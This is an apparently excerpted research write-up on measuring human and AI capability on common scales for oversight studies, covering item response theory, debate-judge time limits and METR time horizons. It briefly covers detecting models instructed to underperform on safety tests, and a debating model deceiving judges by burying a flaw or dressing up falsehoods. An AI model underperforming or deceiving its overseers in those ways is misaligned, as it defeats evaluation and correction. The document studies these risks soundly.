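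With all 38 benchmarks included, the average human came out as more capable than the domain experts because the groups had taken different tests. Ordinary people had mostly taken tests of common sense, which they find easy and AI models have historically found hard. The fit estimated difficulty mainly from model scores, so it rated those tests as hard and the people who passed them as highly capable. Researchers had tested "Skilled Generalists" almost entirely on difficult science questions. On GPQA Diamond, a four-choice test written for specialists, highly educated people from other fields scored 21.9%, which is below chance.

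The lab then removed eight benchmarks on which the order of difficulty differed between humans and AI models, and the expected ranking appeared. The scores below for the groups and two models are on the original Rosetta Stone scale, which has smaller numbers than ECI.

| Test taker | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain Expert | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
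| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 |
| Top Performer | 4.53 |

These numbers are unreliable as the human marks on an oversight chart. Most groups have only two to four scores. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, one computer science student represents the Skilled Generalists and one three-time Olympiad gold medallist represents the Top Performers. Working conditions also differ, and none match those of a judge who has five minutes. The committee's result on FrontierMath, a set of research-grade mathematics problems, pools the answers of teams who had four and a half hours and internet access.

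The choice of benchmarks partly determines the answer. People and models fit on one scale here because the lab kept the benchmarks on which roughly the same things are difficult for both, and removed those that didn't fit.

### When a question is harder for one group

Psychometricians call this problem differential item functioning. A question functions differently for two groups if people from each group with the same overall ability have different chances of answering it correctly. For instance, an arithmetic problem about baseball scores may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game, even if their arithmetic is just as good. A difference in the groups' average scores alone does not show that a question has this problem, since one group may be better at the subject.

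Suppose an exam has equal numbers of specialist science questions and visual puzzles. A person gets half of each kind right, while a model gets 88% of the science questions and 12% of the puzzles right.

| | Science | Puzzles | Whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| What a one-ability fit predicts for both | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| Model's lead in Elo points | +346 | −346 | 0 |

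The Rasch model gives the person and the AI model the same ability because their total scores are equal. It also estimates that science questions are easy and puzzles are hard, which is true only for the AI model. The capability gap measured by the whole exam is zero, but if the person had to check the AI model's science answers, the gap would be 346 points in the AI model's favour, or odds of more than 7 to 1.

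The gap also depends on the mix of questions, even if neither the person nor the model changes. If three quarters of the exam were science, the model would score 69% and lead by 139 points based on total scores. If only one quarter were science, it would trail by 139 points.

In the algebra, differential functioning appears as an extra term. Let question $j$ have difficulty $\delta_j$ for people and $\delta_j + d_j$ for models. If exactly one of the two answers it correctly, the log-odds that it was the person are

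$$\lambda_{\text{person}} - \lambda_{\text{model}} + d_j$$

The shared difficulty $\delta_j$ cancels as before, but $d_j$ remains. If every $d_j$ and every model's ability increase by one unit, the predictions stay the same, but the gap between people and models changes by one unit. Test results alone therefore can't determine the gap, however many there are. Determining it requires assuming that certain questions are equally hard for both groups, or that the extra difficulties $d_j$ average to zero.

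Test designers face the same choice when they compare two human populations, such as pupils taking an exam in different languages. They can at least argue from the content that an arithmetic problem without words is the same problem in both languages. This kind of argument is much weaker for people and language models, which can fail at a task for entirely different reasons.

The extra difficulty a model faces may not be a fixed number. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that test theories developed for people treat errors as random noise, whereas a model's errors often depend systematically on wording, formatting and context. A question could then be harder for models than for people in one phrasing and easier in another. Most benchmarks can't detect this variation because they use only one phrasing.

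Experimenters can check whether a particular person fits a scale built from models by using a statistic called person-fit, which flags test takers who fail easy questions while passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested it on models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They estimated question difficulties from the answers of up to 192 models on safety benchmarks, then told some models to behave with maximum caution on part of a test. The statistic flagged at least 80% of these cases, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the ordinary models. A person might well be flagged too when the question difficulties come only from models. If most people were flagged, a single rating for both groups would be hard to defend.

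### AUDITA: quiz players and audio models

The human scores in the lab's fit came from many different studies. In *AUDITA*, Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues (2026) instead gave people and models questions from the same set of 9,690 audio questions, mostly trivia such as which song a clip comes from. They collected 1,517 answers from people recruited from online quiz communities and tested 18 models. They then estimated ability from the individual answers rather than from benchmark averages.

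| | Accuracy, free answers | Ability, 95% interval | Accuracy, multiple choice | Ability, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.1% | −0.00 to 0.10 | 60.2% | 0.06 to 0.11 |
| Models, average | 8.9% | −3.10 to −2.72 | 15.7% | −2.64 to −2.26 |

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an ability of −1.66 on free answers, still well below the human average. This shows that fitting people and models jointly is practical. The two groups are so far apart here that modest errors wouldn't change which one is ahead, but the size of the gap, which an oversight curve depends on, is less certain.

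One reason for doubt is that the models scored well below the 25% expected from guessing on multiple-choice questions. Kabir and colleagues attribute this to models consistently preferring plausible wrong options. If so, the wrong options mislead models more than people, which is a sign of differential functioning. But when the models saw only the question and the options, without the audio, they scored 1.29%, which would be hard to do by choosing an option every time. Some of the failures may have been refusals or replies that the scoring couldn't read, and a fitted rating would count those as lack of ability.

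The human results are also uncertain. Participants could answer the categories of questions that suited their expertise. Item response theory can correct for some people getting easier questions, but not for each person choosing the subject they know best. Human accuracy on environmental sounds is also given as 86.7% in one passage and 35.7% in another. The higher figure matches the one reported elsewhere for the best participants. The models scored 14.9% on these questions, so the gap is either about 72 or about 21 percentage points.

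### Several abilities instead of one

If a single rating can't describe both models and people, a set of several might. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), rates every model and each of nine human groups on four abilities. Each benchmark draws on these abilities in different proportions. The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that define them: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks), and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests).

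Models and people rank very differently depending on the axis. In late August 2026, the best models were above every human group in science, but below every group except average humans in fluid intelligence. On agentic tasks, they had roughly reached the level of the Skilled Generalists. The four-axis version also predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did, which is good evidence that a single rating loses real information.

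This approach relies more heavily on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test taker and benchmark have a score, and without added assumptions, repeated runs of the fit gave different answers. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis, and nudged the fit toward placing each new model above its predecessor. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, with the best models still below the average human in fluid intelligence.

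An oversight study could place a judge and a model on whichever axis is closest to the study's task. The same judge and model would then have a different capability gap in a debate about a chemistry paper than in a debate about a visual puzzle. This is more believable than one gap for every task, but it gives up the single horizontal axis that made a general rating attractive.

### Measuring the question instead of the test takers

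In all these fits, a question's difficulty depends on who took the test. Two other methods fix it in advance.

Zhou and colleagues wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of particular fields. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to "5 or more" and gives three example questions per level. A classic puzzle about a character's false belief may be at level 4 for social understanding and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 benchmark questions. A test taker's ability on each scale then depends on how its success changes as the demand rises, not on other test takers' results. A system at level 2 on a scale should fail a question that demands level 4, however strong it is on other scales.

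A person could answer the same questions and get the same kind of profile without changing any model's profile. The list of abilities is meant to apply to both humans and machines, but Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method only with 15 language models. The scales may fit people less well. They remark that working memory and processing speed, two standard notions in human psychology, tell us little about AI systems, but these abilities may matter most for a judge who has five minutes to read a long transcript. One of the 18 scales does cover the volume of a task, but nobody has shown that a given volume burdens a hurried reader and a language model equally.

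Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, goes further and claims a ratio scale. The test, C-test ONE, asks for the next five terms of a sequence. One example begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, the first letters of the symbols of the chemical elements. To set the difficulty, the method looks for the cheapest hint $p$ that leads a small reference model from the visible terms $x$ to the right continuation:

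$$\text{difficulty} = \min_p \left\{ c(p \mid x) + \log_2 \tau(p, x) \right\}$$

Here $c$ is the number of bits needed to specify the hint, and it is lower for hints to which the reference model assigns a higher probability. The term $\tau$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that the reference model processes. A hint with a probability of one in a million takes about 20 bits to specify. If the reference model then needs 1,024 tokens, this adds another 10 bits, for a total of 30. Each additional bit doubles the amount of searching. A model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, so a model at 160 bits would be twice as able as one at 80. Neither Elo ratings nor ECI allows this kind of ratio comparison.

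The difficulty measure works reasonably well for models. Twelve models took the test. With the reference model Qwen3-14B, 51 of the 151 generated sequences passed all the checks. Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. For the ten models that had an ECI, the correlation between ECI and ability as measured by the test was 0.76.

The ratios are less certain because they depend on the reference model. Hernández-Orallo reports the difficulties at which each model's fitted success rate passes two thirds and one third. The midpoint between these two difficulties gives the model's ability.

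| Model | Difficulty set by Qwen3-14B | Difficulty set by Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 160 bits | about 152 bits |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 87 bits | about 78 bits |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | about 77 bits | about 98 bits |

GPT-5.6 Sol is nearly twice as able as Claude Haiku 4.5 when measured with either reference model. But it is 2.1 times as able as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with one reference model and 1.5 times with the other, which reverses the ranking of the two weaker models. Some of this discrepancy may be due to chance, since Phi-4 certified only 38 sequences.

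Hernández-Orallo did not test people. A person's result would also come out in bits, but those bits measure how much searching a language model needs. Continuing "William I, William II, Henry I" takes little searching for a model that has absorbed the list of English monarchs, while someone who never learned the list may have no way to work out the answer. Differential functioning could therefore be built into the unit. A fairly easy check would be to give the 51 sequences to a group of people and see whether they, too, succeed less often as the number of bits rises.

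## How much skill does extra time give a judge?

A judge with an hour per debate should do better than the same judge with five minutes. If experimenters knew how many rating points extra time adds, they could test people at a few time limits and work out their ratings at any other. They could also work out how long a person would need to judge as well as a particular model.

The conversion starts with tests of the same group of people against the same models at several time budgets, with fresh questions each time. The Elo formula turns each success rate into a rating, and the experimenters fit a curve through the ratings. The simplest curve is a straight line against the logarithm of time:

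$$R(t) = a + b \log_2 t$$

Here $t$ is the time budget in minutes, $a$ is the rating with one minute, and $b$ is the number of points that each doubling of the time adds. Suppose a group rates 1100 with five minutes and 1180 with ten. Then $b$ is 80, and the formula predicts 1260 with twenty minutes and 1420 with eighty. A model rated 1300 as a judge has a time-equivalent skill of about 28 minutes, because the group would need that long to match it.

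This form assumes that going from one minute to two helps as much as going from one hour to two, and it has no ceiling. But someone who has read everything and thought it over twice probably gains little from another hour. A second form allows for that:

$$R(t) = R_{\max} - d\,t^{-k}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the rating with unlimited time, $d$ is the shortfall with one minute, and $k$ sets how fast the shortfall shrinks. This form assumes that a ceiling exists and that each doubling of time removes the same fraction of the remaining shortfall. If $k$ is 1, that fraction is a half, and the same two measurements put the ceiling at 1260 and the eighty-minute rating at 1250, so people can't match the model rated 1300 however long they take. Measurements at two time budgets can't distinguish these curves, so an experiment needs at least three budgets, and more to check the value of $k$.

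Measuring $b$ precisely takes many hours of judging. With 100 judgments at each time budget, each rating would have the same 71-point margin of error as in the earlier example, and the difference between two ratings would have a margin of about 100 points, so a gain of 80 points could not be distinguished from zero. Using budgets that are further apart helps. Five and eighty minutes are four doublings apart, which cuts the margin on $b$ to about 25 points if the line is straight, but the eighty-minute judgments alone would take 133 hours.

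Chess programs are easier to test, and only their thinking time changes. In *Doubling of time control*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, a tester matched the engine Komodo 9.3 against a copy with twice as much time, and continued through eight doublings. The first doubling added 144 rating points and the last added 51. The logarithmic form, fitted to the first two doublings, predicts a total gain of 1,108 points, but the actual total was 766. The rating formula may explain part of the decline in gains. One forum member argued that longer games have more draws because both sides play more carefully, and that draws narrow the rating gap even if the moves are still improving.

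### Chess players who give up half their clock

For people, some of the most useful data come from Lichess, a free chess site. In some of its tournaments, players can "berserk", giving up half their time before the game starts. *Fair time handicaps*, an analysis on the site, took tens of thousands of tournament games and kept those in which only the stronger player berserked and both players were rated between 1500 and 2300. It then used the Elo formula to calculate the rating at which the berserking players had performed.

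| Length of game | Time given up | Rating loss | Loss per minute given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 155 | 62 |
| 3 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 168 | 112 |
| 1 minute | 0.5 minutes | 293 | 586 |

An 1800-rated player who berserks in a five-minute game therefore plays like someone rated 1645. The logarithmic form predicts the same rating loss each time a player's time is halved. The loss is nearly the same in the two longer games, but almost twice as large in one-minute games.

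One possible reason is that players spend some of their time on things other than thinking, such as moving the pieces. If every player spends 21 seconds that way and the logarithmic form applies to the remaining time, 139 points per doubling gives losses of 155, 167 and 294. These are very close to the actual results, though two adjustable numbers can easily fit three results by luck. Judges similarly have to read the question and find their way around the page before they can weigh anything, so a one-minute limit may leave them with much less than half the thinking time of a two-minute limit.

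The analysis estimates larger handicaps by fitting a curve to the three losses and applying it repeatedly. In games with four minutes plus two seconds per move, halving a player's time once lowers their performance by about 156 rating points, and halving it twice lowers it by about 343. The second figure is an extrapolation, since nobody in the data halved their time twice. Five players tried out the handicaps in a tournament, where a player rated 2217 once started with 1:01 on the clock against 4:00 for an opponent rated 1969. The favourites scored 10½ out of 20, which is encouraging, but after only 20 games the handicaps could still be off by about 150 rating points in either direction.

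A more serious weakness is that players choose to berserk. Those who do are probably good at fast chess, so an ordinary player might lose more than 155 points if someone else cut their time. Some may also berserk when they don't care much about the result, which would make the estimate too high. An oversight experiment should assign time limits at random to avoid this problem.

### Does hurry cost strong players more?

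*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) used blitz chess tournaments to study how much of a player's overall skill shows when there is little time to calculate. In blitz, each player has five minutes for the whole game, or about 7.5 seconds per move by The Chess Drum's estimate. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings, even though the players had less than 5% of the normal time.

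This is a correlation of 0.9, so the people who are best at slow chess are mostly also the best at fast chess. It does not mean that players keep 81% of their skill, because the correlation would be perfect even if everyone played exactly 300 points worse in blitz. A short time limit may therefore be good enough for finding the best judges in a group, but the correlation doesn't measure how much worse each judge does when rushed.

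Time pressure also narrows the differences between players. Burns found this, though less so among stronger players. In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) found that skill differences predict results less well as time limits tighten, both in games on an online server and in world championship matches. If a 400-point lead in slow chess shrinks to 300 in fast chess, the stronger player has lost 100 points more than the weaker one.

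Gobet and Simon (1996) reported in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* that Garry Kasparov's rated skill was only slightly lower when he played about half a dozen grandmasters at once. He lost about 100 rating points. Van Harreveld and colleagues question whether that loss is slight, since it would have moved him from first in the world to around tenth.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, examined single chess moves instead of game results. They used positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the outcome of perfect play, and counted a move as a blunder if it made that outcome worse for the player. In three-minute online games, the blunder rate fell steeply as the time left on the clock rose from zero to about ten seconds, and changed little after that. Extra time reduced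 blunders by a larger proportion among higher-rated players.

*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) seems to contradict this, because it found that time pressure changed stronger players' moves less. Both findings may be right if one concerns proportions and the other absolute amounts. Suppose extra time cuts a strong player's blunder rate from 10% to 5% and a weak player's from 30% to 20%. The strong player's rate falls by a larger proportion (a half rather than a third), but the weak player's falls by more percentage points (10 rather than 5). If avoiding a blunder counts as a win, the strong player gains more on the Elo scale, with 130 points to the weak player's 94.

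In Anderson and colleagues' data, the difficulty of the position mattered more than skill or time. Players rated 1200 with five to eight seconds left blundered less often in positions where 40% of the legal moves were blunders than players rated 1800 with 42 to 58 seconds left did in positions where 80% were. Extra time helped somewhat less in the more difficult positions.

An extra minute therefore has no fixed value in points. Even if the logarithmic form were exactly right and $b$ were 80, the sixth minute would be worth 21 points and the sixty-first about 2. $b$ also changes with the strength of the player and the difficulty of the position, so a conversion fitted to one group of judges on one kind of question can't simply be reused for a different group or kind of question.

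Estimating skill from a performance also requires knowing how long it took. *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM* (2024) trained a neural network to estimate players' ratings from their games. Adding the time spent on each move reduced its average error by 57 rating points overall, and by 92 in bullet, a very fast form of chess. Without the clock times, the network couldn't easily distinguish a weak player from a strong one who was rushing.

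### Human judges with 60, 90 and 120 seconds

There is much less evidence on human judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave online workers two possible answers to a question about a QuALITY story. One group could see only the story, a second also had short quotations supporting each answer, and a third had the quotations and a written argument for each answer.

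In the pilots, the researchers began with a limit of 60 seconds, raised it to 90 for half of the questions in the second round, and compared 90 with 120 in the third. Accuracy rose only very slightly. The increase was largest for judges who had only the story, although workers had asked for more time because they couldn't finish reading the arguments. Judges were slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. Practice may have affected the comparison between 60 and 120 seconds, since those limits were never used in the same round, and workers in the main study improved by about four percentage points as they gained experience.

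Many judges probably didn't need the extra time they were offered. The main study had a 90-second limit, and the median worker finished in 69 seconds with the story alone and in less than a minute in the other two conditions. Workers earned a fixed sum per question plus a bonus for a correct answer, so taking longer lowered their hourly pay unless it made them more accurate. A time budget is only an upper limit, so experimenters should also report how much of it people use.

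Another reason for the flat result is that two minutes is very short for these stories. Reading one takes 15 to 30 minutes, so a judge can read 3% to 7% of it in one minute and 7% to 13% in two. The gain from extra time must be much larger later on. Bowman and colleagues' participants got 48.6% of QuALITY questions right in five minutes, while the published estimate for readers with no time limit is 93.5%. If those readers took 15 to 30 minutes, the difference is worth roughly 180 to 300 Elo points per doubling of time. These numbers are rough because the two groups were different people, but they suggest an S-shaped curve, which neither of the two formulas has. The curve is flat while the judge has seen almost nothing, steep while they get through the story, and flat again once they have read it.

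*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with counter-arguments, limited judges to five minutes per judgment. The limit was based on a pilot in which the better half of the judges first judged without the story and without a time limit, then got access to the story. Three quarters of the first judgments took at most 101 seconds, and three quarters of those with the story took at most 195, which adds up to almost five minutes. The limit therefore gave judges enough time to consider the arguments and search the story, but not to read all of it.

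After their second judgment, with weak incentives to abstain, judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% and abstained on the rest. Those who also saw arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not significant. Comparing these results with the 90-second study can't isolate the effect of extra time, because the five-minute judges were freelancers whom the researchers had chosen for their accuracy, and they could abstain.

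### More time does not always help

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) randomly assigned 393 participants either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents and write an essay. The participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer over polluted water, and the essay had to justify their decision. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how far a source could be trusted, and lost points for mistakes.

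| | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Essay score, no AI assistant | 2.75 | 5.76 |
| Essay score, AI assistant throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Main ideas recalled out of 7, no assistant | 2.11 | 2.99 |
| Factual statements judged correctly, no assistant | 50.0% | 57.9% |

Tripling the time more than doubled the essay score of people without an assistant, but it raised their accuracy on factual statements by only 7.9 percentage points, or about 35 Elo points per doubling of time. How valuable the extra time seems therefore depends on the measure, even for the same people doing the same task.

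The assistant, based on GPT-4o, also changed how much people gained from extra time. People who had it throughout gained 1.22 essay points from having 30 minutes instead of 10, compared with 3.01 for people without it. They scored higher than the unassisted group at 10 minutes and lower at 30, though neither difference was statistically significant. Zhi and colleagues did find strong evidence that the effect of extra time depends on when people have the assistant. A time conversion fitted to unaided people may therefore be wrong for judges who work with an AI system, as many would in practice.

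Simple judgments may benefit from a tight time limit. *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) asked online workers to judge whether documents were relevant to a search topic. Time limits improved the quality of the judgments, which was highest at 25 to 30 seconds. *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) compared limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds on a similar task and found no significant difference in quality. Deciding what a document is about is much easier than deciding which of two debaters is lying, so these results are little help in estimating how long a debate judge needs, but they do show that experimenters can't assume more time will improve judgments.

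Records of how long people chose to take can't replace such experiments. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judged whether pieces of content were true and whether an AI had written them. Judgments that took more than 34 seconds were right about truth 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for faster ones. In Anderson and colleagues' chess data, players blundered more on moves they had thought about for longer, even in identical positions, probably because they thought longer when they didn't know what to do. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) found that, within one task, slower workers were more accurate on some items, less accurate on others and no different on the rest.

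### Reading, reasoning and knowledge

A time limit reduces how much a judge can read and how much they can reason about it, but doesn't change what they already know.

In the QuALITY studies, reading seems to be the main constraint. When Parrish and colleagues added quotations in the 90-second study, accuracy rose by about 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on how they had selected the wrong answer. Doubling the time had a much smaller effect. Each quotation showed the judge a relevant part of the story, and clicking on it scrolled to that passage. Rahbariasl likewise found that people judged a paragraph-long excerpt as well as a full document, and in most cases better.

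People also cope with long texts by skimming. *Hear Me Out* (2023) cites earlier work in which judges spent about 10 seconds on 100-word documents and about 25 seconds on 1,000-word ones. Their speed rose from 600 to 2,400 words a minute, so they can't have read the long documents properly. To learn whether hurried judges fail at reading or at reasoning, experimenters could separately test their recall of the text, as Zhi and colleagues did.

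The non-experts who judged debates for Carro and colleagues were limited mainly by their knowledge. The topics were scientific and technological developments such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so a debate took only a few minutes to read. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Even with an hour, they would have had nothing more to read, and they could not have learned the biochemistry just by thinking longer.

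A judge's knowledge is fixed only over short periods. Someone with several weeks could study the subject, which matters when researchers measure tasks in days of human work. A five-minute limit makes experts faster and more careless, but they still know the subject. Experimenters who weaken a model by cutting its reasoning short get a similar judge, because the model keeps what it learned in training.

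### Hurried experts and unhurried novices

If a hurried expert and an unhurried novice are right equally often, they get the same rating. A simple model shows why they may still be very different judges. Let $c$ be the chance that a judge finds the decisive passage, $q$ the chance of a correct verdict after finding it, and $g$ the chance of a correct verdict without it. Then

$$P = c\,q + (1 - c)\,g$$

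Suppose a debate has two possible answers, so $g$ is 50%, and depends on one passage in a long technical report. The expert always understands the passage but has time to find it in only one case out of five. The novice reads everything but understands it poorly.

| | Hurried expert | Unhurried novice |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the passage ($c$) | 20% | 100% |
| Is right after finding it ($q$) | 100% | 60% |
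| Is right overall | 60% | 60% |
| Is right overall if $c$ doubles, up to 100% | 70% | 60% |
| Is right overall if a debater quotes the passage | 100% | 60% |

Although both start with the same score, the expert benefits greatly from a debater who points to the evidence, while the novice needs one who can explain it. The expert also knows when they have found the passage. If the rules allowed abstentions, as in Parrish and colleagues' two-turn study, the expert, unlike the novice, could answer only in those cases and always be right.

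The two judges would also be vulnerable to different kinds of deception. A model could hide a flaw from the expert by burying it on page 90, and could mislead the novice by stating a falsehood in technical language. An experiment with a five-minute limit might therefore make debate look more useful than it would be for people who lack the knowledge to follow the argument, the situation that worries most researchers in scalable oversight.

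In chess, the equivalence holds in the limited sense that a hurried 1800 player scores about as well as an unhurried 1645 player. Researchers disagree about what the hurried player loses. Burns's results suggest that most differences in skill come from fast recognition of familiar patterns, which a hurried player can still use. Van Harreveld and colleagues conclude that slow calculation is at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. If so, hurrying takes away much of what makes strong players strong.

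Parrish and colleagues hurried their judges, and Carro and colleagues recruited non-experts, but neither team compared hurried judges with non-experts on the same debates. To compare them directly, experimenters could set time limits that make a group of experts and a group of novices equally accurate, check whether both groups fail on the same questions, and then bring in stronger debaters. If accuracy fell by about the same amount in both groups, it would be reasonable to use one rating for both.

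## What does it mean to state a model's ability in human hours?

Human time can measure both judges and tasks. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates how long the tasks can get before a model fails more often than it succeeds. That length is the model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. One of the longest, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

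### How METR computes a horizon

People who average about five years of relevant experience attempt the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the product is 8 and its cube root is 2, so the task's length is two hours. A fourth person who gave up after six hours would not change the length.

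The model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits this curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the model's horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50%), and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. This formula has the same form as the ECI formula, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

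Suppose a model solves 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the first and 1 to 4 on the second, so they should be even halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale. That point is two hours, which is four times half an hour and a quarter of eight hours. The slope $\beta$ is 1, so the odds of success are $h/t$. On a four-hour task they are 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. METR also publishes 80% horizons, and this model's would be 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The example is fairly realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

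A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI systems usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in the original measurements. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt and about a third on none.

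### Where the measurements stand

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Some horizons changed a lot, even though the models were the same.

| Model | Horizon on the original tasks | Horizon on the revised tasks |
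|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

In March, METR corrected a mistake in the fit. A term meant to keep the slopes moderate had made the curves too shallow, and removing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's research note on the correction also shows how much the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, depended on other choices. The standard method put it at about 12 hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced it to about 7. Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved reduced the standard estimate to 9 hours, even though this could only add successes, because a few failures on very easy tasks no longer flattened the curve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra,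 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the same model.

The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 4. Correcting for this noise might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR can't rule out that the correction makes no difference.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gave new results for public models on 20 November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can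 Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

### The testers' own horizon

People don't score perfectly on a scale made from their own working times, because METR also recorded how often its testers failed. On the longer tasks, 286 of the 558 attempts in the original study succeeded. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an independent analysis, fits the usual curve to the testers' successes and failures and finds a 50% horizon of 98 minutes. The curve puts their chance of success at 22% on 16-hour tasks, and its slope implies an 80% horizon of about eight minutes.

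The figure is low partly because failures count towards the group's success rate but not towards the task's length. If four people try a task, and one finishes in eight hours while three give up, the task's length is eight hours but the group's success rate is 25%. People who would have needed much longer to finish therefore lower the success rate without raising the task's length. The pass mark also lowers the figure. On seven eight-hour research tasks, Kwa and colleagues set it at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours, so many people who work a full day necessarily fall short.

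Some of the failures may have little to do with ability. The testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks, which is why METR plays down their success rates. The 98-minute horizon therefore applies only to these contractors under these conditions, and it doesn't show that a software engineer is likely to fail at an afternoon's work.

Failed human attempts also affect the models' horizons. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes a typical tester longer than the successful attempts suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took this into account and found horizons 28% to 47% longer. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between testers would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double hardly changed in any version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than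 any single model's position.

Placing one person on the scale would take a long time. The original study collected a little over 800 human attempts in 2,529 hours, an average of about three hours each, even though many of the tasks were very short. At that rate, 30 attempts by one person would take more than 90 hours, and the resulting rating would measure only how well that person does software tasks.

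### Where the human and model curves cross

The 50% mark is an arbitrary place to compare the model's curve with the testers' curve, particularly when people also fall below it on long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the task length at which the two curves cross. The model is more reliable than the testers on tasks shorter than this and less reliable on longer ones.

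For GPT-5, the crossing point is about four and a half hours, compared with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Both curves are at about 36% there, so the model and the humans both usually fail at tasks of that length.

The calculation is easiest with log-odds. Let $a$ be the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and $b$ the amount lost with each doubling of the task's length. The crossing point $t^*$, in minutes, is then

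$$\log_2 t^* = \frac{a_{\text{model}} - a_{\text{people}}}{b_{\text{model}} - b_{\text{people}}}$$

Claude Opus 4.5 starts about 0.76 ahead of the testers. It loses 0.40 per doubling and they lose 0.38, so its lead shrinks by only 0.02 per doubling and lasts for about 38 doublings. The published crossing point, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. That figure should not be taken literally, because the two lines are nearly parallel and a tiny error in either slope moves their crossing point enormously.

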